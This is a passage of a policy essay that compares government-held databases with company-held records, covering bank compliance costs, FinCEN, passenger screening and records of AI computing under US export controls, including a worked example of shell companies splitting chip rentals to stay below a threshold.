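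Inspectors general are in a similar position. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and in 2025 his administration held back funding for the council that coordinates their work, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The Justice Department office that exposed the exigent letters has lost 99 employees since the end of the Biden administration, leaving 477, according to Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*. A former official told Reuters that the office had started to avoid "the high-profile stuff", but the office denies avoiding difficult or controversial reviews. The internal watchdog at the Treasury, which includes FinCEN, lost nearly a third of its staff, according to a report by House Democrats described in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026).

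Inspectors general at Cabinet departments also issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. The number of reports is a crude measure, since a review as large as the one into exigent letters matters more than dozens of routine audits. But that review took years of staff time, and smaller offices will find such work harder.

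Weak government auditors are a problem for private retention too, because an inspector general, not the three companies involved, stopped the exigent letters. A company at least keeps its own copy of the requests, and the president can't fire its lawyers. On oversight alone, private retention seems somewhat better while the government's auditors are weak. With strong auditors, a well-logged central database could be easier to supervise than thousands of firms.

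### What a customer can find out

The woman with the $12,000 deposit is better off while the bank holds her records, though by less than she might expect.

| What she wants to do | Records at her bank | Reports in FinCEN's database |
|---|---|---|
| See the records | Yes, on her statements | No |
| Correct a mistake | Ask the bank | Only if the bank files a corrected report |
| Learn that an official has looked | Usually, if a federal agency uses an administrative subpoena; not if it uses a national security letter | No |
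| Object before an official looks | In court, for some federal demands | No |

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets US citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, but the Treasury has exempted FinCEN's bank reports. The exemption makes sense for suspicious activity reports, which could tip off suspects who read them. It makes less sense for currency transaction reports, since the customer already knows how much cash she brought in and may have supplied the details on the form. Other government databases offer more help with errors, such as a number that a traveller stopped by mistake can add to later bookings.

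Going to court is harder, because people must usually show that a search affected them, and secrecy prevents them from finding out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. *SCOTUS Should Curb Use of State Secrets Privilege in Surveillance Lawsuits*, by the advocacy group TechFreedom, contends that civil lawsuits are the only real route to a judge and that the government uses secrecy claims to block them. Section 702 data comes from companies, so company custody doesn't guarantee that customers will learn of a search either.

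### Safeguards for both models

Every search should leave a log entry with the searcher's name, the person searched for and the reason. A company can require these details before it releases a record, and a government database can be set to block searches that lack them. Someone outside the searching unit should also hold a copy of the log, because the people who make improper searches have the least reason to record them accurately.

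Prior approval works only if nobody can get the data without it. Phone company employees at the FBI could read out a record before anyone had written a request. The USA FREEDOM Act required a judge's approval first, except in emergencies, when the government had seven days to apply to the court. The deadline matters because the FBI sometimes took more than three years to issue the national security letters meant to justify its exigent requests. A database could enforce the same rule by locking the results if approval doesn't arrive in time.

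Deletion dates limit how far back anyone can look only if they cover every copy. The TSA deletes most passenger records within days, but ICE can keep the data it receives from those records. Rules for company-held records need a maximum retention period as well as a minimum, because a duty to keep records for 18 months doesn't stop a company from keeping them for ten years.

Published statistics should count the people affected as well as the requests. The NSA had only 11 call-record targets in 2018, for example, but 19 million phone numbers were involved. With access on demand, the companies and the agency can each publish a total, and a gap between the totals would show that someone had failed to record a request. With a central database, only the agency can count the searches, so an outside auditor has to check its figures against the log.

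## What does each model cost, and who pays?

Logs, auditors and deletion rules add to the cost of collecting, storing and searching records and dealing with mistakes. When the woman pays in $12,000, a teller takes her details, the bank keeps the entry for five years, and someone may later look it up for a detective. If the bank's software wrongly flags her, an analyst spends time clearing her, and she may lose an afternoon fixing the mistake. Under private retention, the bank pays nearly all of the expenses and recovers the money from customers or takes it out of profits. With a central database, taxpayers pay for the storage and searching.

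Storage is the cheapest part, at least for short records. Suppose a phone company has 100 million customers who each make ten calls a day, and each call record takes up 200 bytes. Eighteen months of records would take up about 110 terabytes and cost about $2,200 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud firms charge. Backups, security and a system that can search the records would cost many times more. But the company already needs most of that for billing, so a duty to keep the records adds little cost.

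### What 11 banks spent

The most careful figures for banks come from GAO's 2020 audit, which estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. GAO picked institutions of different sizes, types and locations, then added up staff time, software and payments to outside firms. It left out office space, wear on computers and fines, so the estimates would exclude a penalty like TD Bank's. It also didn't judge the quality of the compliance programmes, and a bank can have low costs because it isn't looking for money laundering. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

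Total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Small banks spent a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance, about 2 per cent at the three smallest compared with about 0.6 per cent at the three largest.

Much of the gap arises because small banks do by hand what big banks do with software. One small credit union manually checked its files against the lists of suspects that FinCEN sends out under section 314(a). Each of that year's 28 lists took about eight hours, and the searches took up about a third of its compliance spending. Most of the other banks needed an hour or less per list. Two community banks checked 5,000 to 6,300 wire transfers by hand, which took 13 and 16 per cent of their compliance budgets, while two of the largest banks each handled more than a million transfers with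 hardly any staff time.

On average, checking customers' identities and risks took 29 per cent of the money, and filing reports took 28 per cent. Audits, training and written procedures took another 18 per cent, and software and general consultants took 17 per cent. The checks on a new account cost between $5 and $44.

A currency transaction report (CTR) cost a bank between $3 and $12 and took about 19 minutes. A suspicious activity report (SAR) cost from about $300 to nearly $18,000. The most expensive SARs came from a small bank that filed only two, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent around 80 hours on each. The cheapest came from a bank that mostly reported customers for splitting their cash deposits. Its staff could write up each of these reports in under two hours.

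About 83 per cent of SAR spending went on monitoring accounts and investigating alerts, and about 7 per cent on filling in and filing the form. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. If FinCEN stopped accepting reports but banks still had to monitor their customers, the banks would save little.

### Industry estimates

Industry estimates are much higher. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that they spent a combined total of about $2.4 billion a year on complying with money-laundering and sanctions rules. The average of about $126 million each is six times GAO's highest figure. A survey commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the cost of financial crime compliance in the US and Canada at $61 billion in 2023. LexisNexis sells compliance software, so it benefits if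 banks see compliance as a huge expense.

Neither number is wrong just because its sponsor has an interest in the result. The Institute's members include banks far larger than any in GAO's sample, and its survey covers sanctions checks, which GAO excluded. But both surveys rely on what firms say they spend, and firms that want lighter rules have little reason to leave anything out. GAO's figures are better evidence than the Institute's of what a particular task costs, but worse evidence of the national total.

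### What the government pays firms for answering

Carriers and banks recover part of what it costs them to give the government records on request. The Stored Communications Act generally requires an agency to pay a provider's reasonable costs of finding and copying records, but it exempts ordinary telephone toll records unless a court finds the request unusually large or burdensome. So a detective often pays nothing for a list of one suspect's calls, and the carrier's other customers bear the cost.

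Phone companies do charge for wiretaps. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that AT&T charged $325 to start one and $10 a day after that, while Verizon charged $775 for the first month and $500 for each later month. These prices are old, and they cover live interception, which takes more work than looking up a stored record. Companies also received part of the $100 million or more spent on the NSA's replacement phone-records programme.

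Federal agencies must also pay banks for many of the records they demand about individuals. The Federal Reserve sets the rates, including $22 an hour for clerical work. FinCEN has assumed $56.76 an hour in estimating paperwork costs, so a bank that answers a federal subpoena probably recovers less than half of its clerical cost.

### What FinCEN spends

The government's costs are easier to find because Congress votes on them. FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027 lists appropriations of $190.2 million for 2025 and $185.2 million for 2026, and a request for $210.2 million for 2027. The bank-report database accounts for only part of this, because the money also pays for writing rules, investigating firms and analysing reports.

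FinCEN's *Capital Investment Plan* separately lists the systems that collect, store and share bank reports. They cost $38.3 million in 2025, and FinCEN expected to spend $52.1 million in 2026 and $40.9 million in 2027. The 2025 spending comes to about $1.30 for each of the nearly 29 million reports that arrived that year, though it also covered keeping older reports and running searches.

The database of company owners cost another $19.4 million in 2025, and FinCEN expected that to rise to $26.2 million in 2027, although US companies were already exempt. If only about 28,000 foreign companies still have to report, the system would cost taxpayers more than $900 a company in 2027. FinCEN made this projection before the final rule and said it would review the costs, so the real figure may be much lower.

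### What ownership filing would have cost companies

Most of the expected cost of the ownership database fell on companies. In *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), the original rule, FinCEN estimated that companies would spend $22.7 billion in the first year, with $21.7 billion for their first reports and $1 billion for updates. Compliance Week reported the same total. FinCEN expected to spend $82 million itself that year, with $72 million to build the system and $10 million for staff, and $35.6 million a year after that. In the first year, companies would have spent about $277 for each dollar that FinCEN spent.

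A first report would have cost $85.14 for a company with one owner and a simple structure, such as the corner shops that opponents often mentioned. It would have cost $2,614.87 for a company with eight owners that also had to name two people who filed its registration papers. FinCEN assumed that 59 per cent of companies were simple, 4.9 per cent complex and the rest in between. The total cost of $21.7 billion, spread over 32.6 million companies, averages about $667 each, so the middle group would have paid about $1,350 per company and nearly three quarters of the total.

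Later estimates vary with the purpose of the document they appear in. FinCEN estimated that exempting US companies in March 2025 would save up to $13.6 billion in the first year and about $9 billion a year afterwards, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2025). In the 2027 budget request, the claimed saving from all of FinCEN's recent deregulation is about $86 billion over ten years. Yet NFIB, the small-business lobby that later sued to stop the Act, estimated in 2020 that an earlier version would cost small businesses an average of $385 million a year.

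NFIB's figure is less than a twentieth of FinCEN's $9 billion. It works out at about $43 per hour of paperwork, against FinCEN's $56.76, so wages explain only a little of the gap. The rest must come from different assumptions about how many companies would file, how long filing would take and whether they would hire a professional. Nobody measured any of these, even though companies filed about 15 million reports before the exemption. I would not put much weight on any of the totals, but companies would have paid far more than FinCEN would have under almost any assumptions.

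FinCEN considered having states collect the details and pass them on, which would have cost the public more than collecting them itself. It estimated that each state would have to spend between $18 million and $54 million on technology, or $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion for fifty states. FinCEN would still have had to build its own system, which it could do for $72 million.

### Passenger screening

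Secure Flight is probably the cheapest system here per person. Congress gave it about $106 million in fiscal year 2016, when TSA screened about 738 million passengers, so it cost about 14 cents per passenger. TSA screened more than 906 million in 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). Even if the programme's budget had doubled since 2016, the 2025 cost would be about 23 cents per passenger.

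Travellers pay a security fee of $5.60 for a one-way trip, so in a sense they cover this budget themselves. The budget leaves out what airlines spent changing their booking systems and the time passengers lose to mistakes. At FinCEN's value of $56.76 an hour, delays would cost about $26 million a year if one passenger in a thousand lost half an hour to a wrong match.

### Why the totals don't compare

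FinCEN's database is cheap largely because banks do the expensive work before a report reaches it. The gap between FinCEN's $190 million and the industry's $61 billion therefore doesn't show that central databases are cheaper overall.

| Task | Cost | Date of estimate | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on a new bank account | $5 to $44 | 2018 | The bank |
| A currency transaction report | $3 to $12 | 2018 | The bank |
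| A suspicious activity report | About $300 to $18,000 | 2018 | The bank |
| Handling one new report at FinCEN | About $1.30 | Fiscal year 2025 | Taxpayers |
| A company's first ownership report | $85 to $2,615 | 2022 forecast | The company |
| Checking one passenger | About 14 cents | Fiscal year 2016 | Taxpayers, partly through a fee |

The cost of a central database is also easier to see than the cost of private retention. Congress can read FinCEN's budget and cut it, but bank customers usually can't see what they pay for compliance. Ten of the 11 banks GAO studied charged no separate fee for it, though some said their general fees and interest rates had to cover all their overheads. A government that wants more records without a fight over spending therefore has a reason to choose private retention, even where a public system would cost less in total.

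The figures also mix costs that the law adds with costs companies would have anyway. A bank, for example, would want to know a borrower's name even if no law required it. Only the extra work is a cost of a retention duty, and GAO's study doesn't separate it. FinCEN's ownership estimate is closer to the extra cost alone, because most companies had no other reason to fill in that form.

### Reporting every large cash payment, or asking when needed

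The comparison is clearest for CTRs because the costs to banks and to FinCEN are both known. If each report costs a bank $7, GAO's average across the 11 banks, and costs FinCEN $1.30 to handle, the 21.5 million CTRs filed in fiscal year 2025 would have cost banks and FinCEN about $179 million together.

Now suppose Congress abolished the reports, banks kept their deposit records, and investigators asked for them by legal order. Assume that each order takes the bank one hour and the investigator two, at $56.76 an hour, so an order costs about $170. With *R* reports a year at cost *c* each, and orders at cost *a*, reporting is cheaper only if investigators would otherwise need more than

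*Rc* / *a*

orders. Here that is about 1.05 million a year.

Agencies searched FinCEN's database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, so the two models would cost the same at about eight orders per case. Many investigations would need fewer orders, which favours access on demand. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Orders a year at which costs are equal | Orders per case |
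|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 million | 8 |
| Each order takes ten hours instead of three | 315,000 | 2.4 |
| Half the bank's $7 remains, because it must still record who brought the cash | 610,000 | 4.6 |

The calculation also assumes that investigators know which bank to ask. If they don't, they can find out with a 314(a) request. If each of the 13,887 institutions spends an hour on each of 28 lists a year, the searches cost about $22 million, or about $340 for each of the 64,259 matches. The 133,000 cases also leave out most of the 61.4 million searches that federal agencies now run through their own systems, which nobody could replace with individual orders. On cost alone, access on demand compares well if agencies look people up one at a time but poorly if they check names in bulk.

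Currency transaction reports (CTRs) accounted for only about 3 per cent of compliance spending at the 11 banks GAO studied, so the choice of model would barely change what banks spend on checking and monitoring customers.

### Customers whom banks turn away

Some of the cost doesn't appear in anyone's accounts because banks avoid it by refusing customers. At least six of the 11 banks GAO studied didn't serve money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and firms that send money abroad. A representative of one community bank said that, without higher fees, these accounts don't earn enough to pay for the monitoring. Another small bank decided not to open a branch near a college campus, partly because it would have had to monitor many international students.

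Banks also close existing accounts. In a separate GAO survey, 40 of 86 responding banks with money-transmitter customers had closed at least one of those customers' accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. GAO estimated that 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border, give or take 11 points, had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In 2016, branches there filed on average two and a half times as many SARs as branches in other high-risk counties, so an ordinary customer near the border costs more to keep.

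Some of those customers were presumably launderers, and the rules were meant to close their accounts. The others had to find another bank, pay more or go back to cash, and no study of compliance costs includes their losses. A migrant who sends money home also loses out if her transfer firm loses its bank account and closes.

One credit union in GAO's sample instead charged its money services business customers a monthly fee towards the cost of monitoring. It filed 17,691 CTRs in 2018, more than any other institution in the sample except the two largest banks. Customers can at least see a fee and decide whether the account is worth it.

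A central database of payments might lead banks to refuse fewer customers if government analysts took over the monitoring, because a risky customer would then take up less of the bank's staff time. Taxpayers would pay for investigating false alarms instead. Banks would still have a reason to turn people away if they remained liable for getting a customer's identity wrong.

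## Which model suits records of AI computing?

Banks turn some customers away because monitoring them costs more than their accounts earn. A cloud provider has much less reason to do so. If an AI chip rents for two dollars an hour (an assumed price), a customer who rents 600 chips for 90 days pays about 2.6 million dollars. A check costing 5,000 dollars would take 0.2 per cent of that. Cost is therefore unlikely to decide who should hold compute records. The contents of those records matter more, and they vary a great deal.

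### What there is to record

Location records show where each chip is and who owns it. The seller knows where it shipped a chip, but after that only the data centre can say whether the chip is still there. Customer records identify who rents the chips and who owns the renter.

Usage records show how many chips of which type a customer had, and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. The total processing performance (TPP) of a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so it can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In 90 days, 600 H100s could do at most about 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Any single job may have used far fewer, because the customer may have run several smaller jobs or left the chips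 idle.

Workload records describe what the chips did. They can contain as little as a note that a job looked like training, or as much as the customer's code, data and finished model.

These records also differ in how easily a customer can fake them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already collect names, addresses, card details and network addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. Customers can hardly alter billing data, because the provider counts the chips and hours. They can disguise patterns of power use and network traffic, though their jobs would probably run more slowly. Providers typically can't inspect code and data, by design. Officials can therefore trust records of how much computing a customer used much more than records of who the customer is.

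### Bank checks for cloud customers

In 2023 US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips from them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty, modelled on the rules for banks. A provider would add up each customer's computing and check anyone who approached a threshold, set at the amount needed to train the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4. Alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the provider time to act.

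The provider would then collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would keep a record of whom it had supplied or refused. It would report to the government only customers that matched an official "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a US blacklist, one with unclear funding, or one that asked for far more computing than the leading models needed. This is private retention with triggered reports. A provider would need less judgement to apply the profile than a bank needs to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significant ties" to a country of concern.

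Egan and Heim expected the scheme to be cheap, because few customers would reach the threshold and the providers serving them were rich. Customers placing orders of that size usually negotiate with sales staff, so the provider already knows about them. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be far below or far above the threshold.

Parts of the proposal are out of date. It relied partly on FinCEN's database of company owners to identify who was behind shell companies, but that database no longer covers US companies. Its threshold was also much higher than the one the government later chose. It cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer renting 758 H100s, enough to pass the current export-control threshold, would take almost four years to spend that much. At the lower threshold there are probably more borderline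 customers, and it is easier to split an order.

Heim, Egan and six others developed the idea in 2024 in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which argues that providers should also secure AI models, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. It treats keeping records and reporting them as separate duties. In many cases a provider would hold the information until officials used an existing legal power to get it, but regulators might require it to report a large training run without being asked. Before giving a developer the chips, a provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

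The US government had begun to act by then. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, which led the department to propose its reporting rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. Shortly before he did, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide. A buyer could receive chips with up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Approved companies could build data centres abroad if they accepted limits and reported to BIS. Some of them had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

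BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so its location reports provide no evidence of how well such a system works. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration still imposed many of the rule's customer checks in individual deals. In January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) set similar terms for licences to export certain chips to China. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the US.

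### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS went further in November by requiring a licence for chips knowingly sent to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, are enough to exceed that threshold. A fixed TPP threshold therefore tightens as chips improve, much as inflation has tightened the 10,000-dollar threshold for cash reports.

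The rule depends mainly on what the supplier knows, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS expects suppliers to keep evidence of their customer checks, which must cover whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to have known unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

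This is an indirect form of private retention, because the chip seller holds evidence about its customers' customers. The arrangement lets BIS reach foreign data centres that might ignore a subpoena but need American chips. However, a data centre may have to tell its supplier about its clients, and the supplier may also be a competitor, since Egan and Heim list Nvidia among the companies that rent out computing. A data centre in that position might prefer to send the information to BIS.

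The same rule also creates monthly reports. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. Each report is due by the first business day of the next month and must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). For other buyers in those countries, BIS can learn similar details from licence applications. BIS is building a small central database of chip sales in these five countries, while relying on suppliers' files for much of the rest of the world.

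The law firm Jones Day notes that the rule also covers remote access to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries (*United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that this applies even if the customer renting the chips is based elsewhere. A supplier would then need to know what a data centre's customer does for its own clients, which is a lot to expect of a hardware seller.

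The rule has a large domestic gap because it covers only chips in foreign data centres, so a Chinese-owned company that rents 2,000 H100s in Ohio falls outside it. The rule also counts how many chips a company can use but not how long it uses them. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it could do 24 times as much computing.

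Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business is looser than BIS's. Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies and comply with Nvidia's limit, but those chips have more than five times the TPP that BIS allows without a licence.

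### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's power to make the rule is uncertain because it used to treat renting out computing time as a service outside its rules. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

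BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Many of them will see this as a new rule applied to old conduct, because BIS had let the market grow on the understanding that no licence was needed.

A court might reject the control on services and still uphold most of the record-keeping. The supplier's checks apply when it ships a chip, where BIS's authority is strongest. A data centre that already has its chips has a better argument against the rule. If it starts renting too much computing to a Chinese company, the rule counts this as a "transfer" that needs BIS's permission, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments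 until 19 January, so the details may still change.

### Three shell companies

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 1,800 H100s for 90 days. It sets up shell companies in Singapore, Ireland and Delaware, and each rents 600 chips from a different American cloud provider, at data centres in Norway, Japan and Australia. Each shell company has access to 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 28.5 million is more than twice the threshold.

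BIS adds up all covered companies' access at one data centre, or across data centres that share work as a unified whole. If the three shells had rented from the same data centre, they would have passed the line together. At three separate data centres, each stays below it unless other covered companies already rent at least 158 H100s there. The rental may therefore be legal in Norway and illegal in Japan because of other tenants the shells know nothing about. If the Shenzhen company connected its three clusters to train one model, BIS might argue that the data centres were linked, but the providers might not know about the connection.

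If providers only have to keep records, each one has a customer file and invoices for about 1.3 million chip-hours. If the shell companies name their true owner, each provider knows it has a Chinese customer but has nothing to report, because the customer's use is below the threshold. Nobody can see the total. If the shell companies name three different stand-ins as owners, each provider sees an ordinary foreign company.

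Suppose Congress gave BIS a power like section 314(a), under which FinCEN sends suspects' names to banks, and BIS had a tip about the Singapore company. A query with that company's name would produce one match, for 600 chips. BIS could then use a legal order to get the provider's file and find the bank account that paid the bills. A second query, for that account, would find the other two shells if they had paid from it too. Banks get two weeks to answer each query, so two rounds at that pace would take almost a third of the rental, and BIS would need the tip to begin.

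With central reporting, every provider would send BIS a monthly list of its larger customers, their owners and the number of chips they rented. Suppose one owner rented 600 chips through each of three companies. If the companies reported the owner's real name, software could add up the rentals after the first month, before anyone suspected anything. If they reported false names, they would look unrelated, and the list would need to include payment accounts or directors' passport numbers to connect them.

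| What officials have | If the shells name their true owner | If they name three stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider's own files | Three separate Chinese customers, none over the line | Three ordinary customers |
| A query with one shell's name | 600 chips | 600 chips |
| A query with the owner's name | All 1,800 chips | Nothing |
| A query with the payment account | All 1,800 chips, if the shells share it | The same |
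| Monthly reports with owners' names | All 1,800 chips, without a tip | Three unrelated customers |
| Monthly reports with owners and payment accounts | All 1,800 chips, without a tip | All 1,800 chips, if the shells share an account |

Central reporting fails if its threshold is too high, because customers can avoid it by splitting their rentals among providers. To rent *N* chips without exceeding a threshold of *f* at any provider, a customer needs at least *N*/*f* providers, rounded up. At a threshold of 757 H100s, the largest number within BIS's line, the Shenzhen company would need three providers to get 1,800 chips. At a threshold of 100, it would need 18.

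Splitting rented chips into small lots also limits what the customer can do with them. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that training a large AI system requires chips in the same place, so 18 clusters of 100 chips in different countries would be poorly suited to it. They would work much better for inference or for training many small models. A low reporting threshold would therefore make it hard to hide a single large training run, but it wouldn't stop a company from renting chips in small lots to serve its users.

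The providers might be able to find the shell companies without the government. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who split their orders, using private set intersection to reveal only the customers they have in common. The technique would work better here than on airline passengers' names, because passport and account numbers either match or don't. But competitors who share customer data risk breaking antitrust law. Regulators have said that companies may generally share information about cyber threats, and providers would probably want similar assurance before sharing customer data.

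### Where the chips are

The case for a central database is strongest for location records. A seller's records show only where a chip went first, and the company most likely to move it illegally is often the one that would have to record the move. Singapore-based Megaspeed, which rented computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If the suspicion is right, requiring Megaspeed to keep accurate records would have done very little to help the government track those chips.

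A government that receives regular reports can compare the seller's account with the buyer's. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps check the reported number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need about seven megawatts before cooling. If a data centre claims to have that many but never uses more than three megawatts in total, either most of its chips are idle or some aren't there, and inspectors could find out which.

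A central government database of AI computing would be small and hold little about individuals. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than ten megawatts of capacity, and only a minority of these host AI chips. A thief would learn how many chips each company owns, which would interest rivals and foreign governments. But large data centres are hard to hide and companies often announce their purchases, so the harm would be moderate.

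Malaysia's reports go to the Malaysian government, so BIS would have to persuade it to share them or collect its own from chip sellers, as it now does for some sales. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips directly, according to Global News. Either way, a smuggler can still send false reports, so the government would have to visit some sites.

### Who rents them

The choice is harder for customer records, because they are the most useful records for enforcing export rules and also the easiest to fake. A central list would carry over false names, as FinCEN's reports on TD Bank did. But it could catch owners who give their real names and split their rentals among providers, and it would let officials check names against intelligence that providers can't see.

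Even an honest provider may struggle to identify the owner. Parker Poe (2026), writing about a separate BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, said no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across the different US lists. It also warned that European data protection law and China's law against foreign sanctions may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data BIS wants. A data centre might therefore have to choose between breaking local law and losing its chip supply.

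The provider also has a reason not to investigate closely, because it may lose a $2.6 million contract if it finds that the Singapore company belongs to the one in Shenzhen. BIS would have to audit providers, as examiners audit banks, using people who understand both shell companies and cloud computing.

Queries would work better for AI computing than for banking because there are far fewer firms to ask. If 20 large providers each spent an hour on a query, at FinCEN's rate of $56.76 an hour, the total cost would be about $1,100. The same hour at all 13,887 institutions that receive FinCEN's lists would cost about $790,000. A list of suspects sent to 20 companies is also much less likely to leak than one sent to thousands. But if Chinese intelligence learned from a leak which shell companies BIS was asking about, it could abandon them and set up others.

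Queries miss smaller providers and foreign ones outside BIS's reach, and a customer who wanted to hide would go to them. The exporter's file fills part of this gap, because even an obscure data centre must buy its chips from someone.

The identity papers should probably stay with the provider, and BIS should receive only a short entry for each large customer, with the owner's name and an identifying number. That would be enough to spot the three shell companies that report their owner honestly. The entry wouldn't include passport scans or home addresses, so a theft from BIS would do less harm to the people concerned.

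### How much computing they use

Usage records are the most reliable and the easiest to collect. Providers can't send accurate bills without them, so a retention duty would add almost no cost. But no provider can see what a customer uses elsewhere, so finding a customer's total use requires a central store or a query to every provider.

Unlike bank records, the totals contain almost no information about anyone's private life, but they are commercially sensitive. A rival who saw a sudden jump in one company's chip-hours might infer that the company had started training a new model. Removing the names wouldn't help much, because so few companies use computing on that scale that anyone in the industry could guess which was which.

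Reporting usage in bands would reveal less. BIS could learn that a customer had used between one and two million chip-hours in a month without seeing daily figures, which the provider could keep in case they were needed later. But bands make it harder to add up a customer's rentals across providers. If three providers each report one to two million, the total lies between three and six million. That range is narrow enough for BIS to decide which customers to ask about, but not to prove that one exceeded a threshold.

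Retention also depends on the record keeper and the customer being different companies. A bank has some reason to keep accurate records because a customer might dispute a bill, but companies such as Google and Meta train models on their own chips and bill nobody for it. Both proposals would extend the rules to computing that a company uses itself. For that computing, a file that officials see only on request would give them little more than the company's word, and regular reports backed by inspections would be better evidence.

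### What the chips ran

Workload contents don't suit a central database. The code, training data and finished model are often an AI company's most valuable property, and a government store of several companies' models would attract hostile intelligence services. Providers already hold workload contents but usually can't read them, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warned in 2024 that providers' normal security was almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. A government copy would give hackers another place to steal the data from. After *Chatrie*, the government would probably also need a warrant to obtain the data.

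Requiring providers to keep workloads would also be risky. A customer may want to delete an old model so that nobody can steal it, and a retention rule would prevent the deletion. Requiring the developer to keep its own description of each large training run, and letting officials compare it with the provider's usage totals, makes more sense.

Technical logs reveal more than billing records but less than the contents of a customer's work. From them, a provider may be able to tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, without reading the customer's code. If a provider recorded ten eight-byte measurements a second from each of 100,000 chips, a year of logs would take up about 250 terabytes. Storing them would cost around 5,000 dollars a month at a monthly price of two cents a gigabyte. The owner of 100,000 chips could easily afford that, so cost is no reason to delete the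 logs.

Accuracy is a better reason for doubt. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes software that learned from more than 3,000 jobs and could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even with a 5 per cent error rate, it would wrongly flag about 500 of 10,000 innocent jobs. Its guesses could help a provider decide which customers to question, but they would be a bad basis for automatic reports to the government.

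Hostile states further complicate the choice of model, because they may be the customer, the hacker or the government of the country where the data centre is located. If a US rule required providers to keep logs, a foreign government could order data centres on its territory to hand them over. Providers could limit the damage by encrypting the logs and keeping the keys in another country, although some governments would object.

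### Choosing record by record

| Record | Harm from a breach | Oversight | Added cost | Finding what matters | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Moderate, mostly commercial | Easy, since officials can visit the site | Low | Poor if only the owner keeps the record | Government, through periodic reports |
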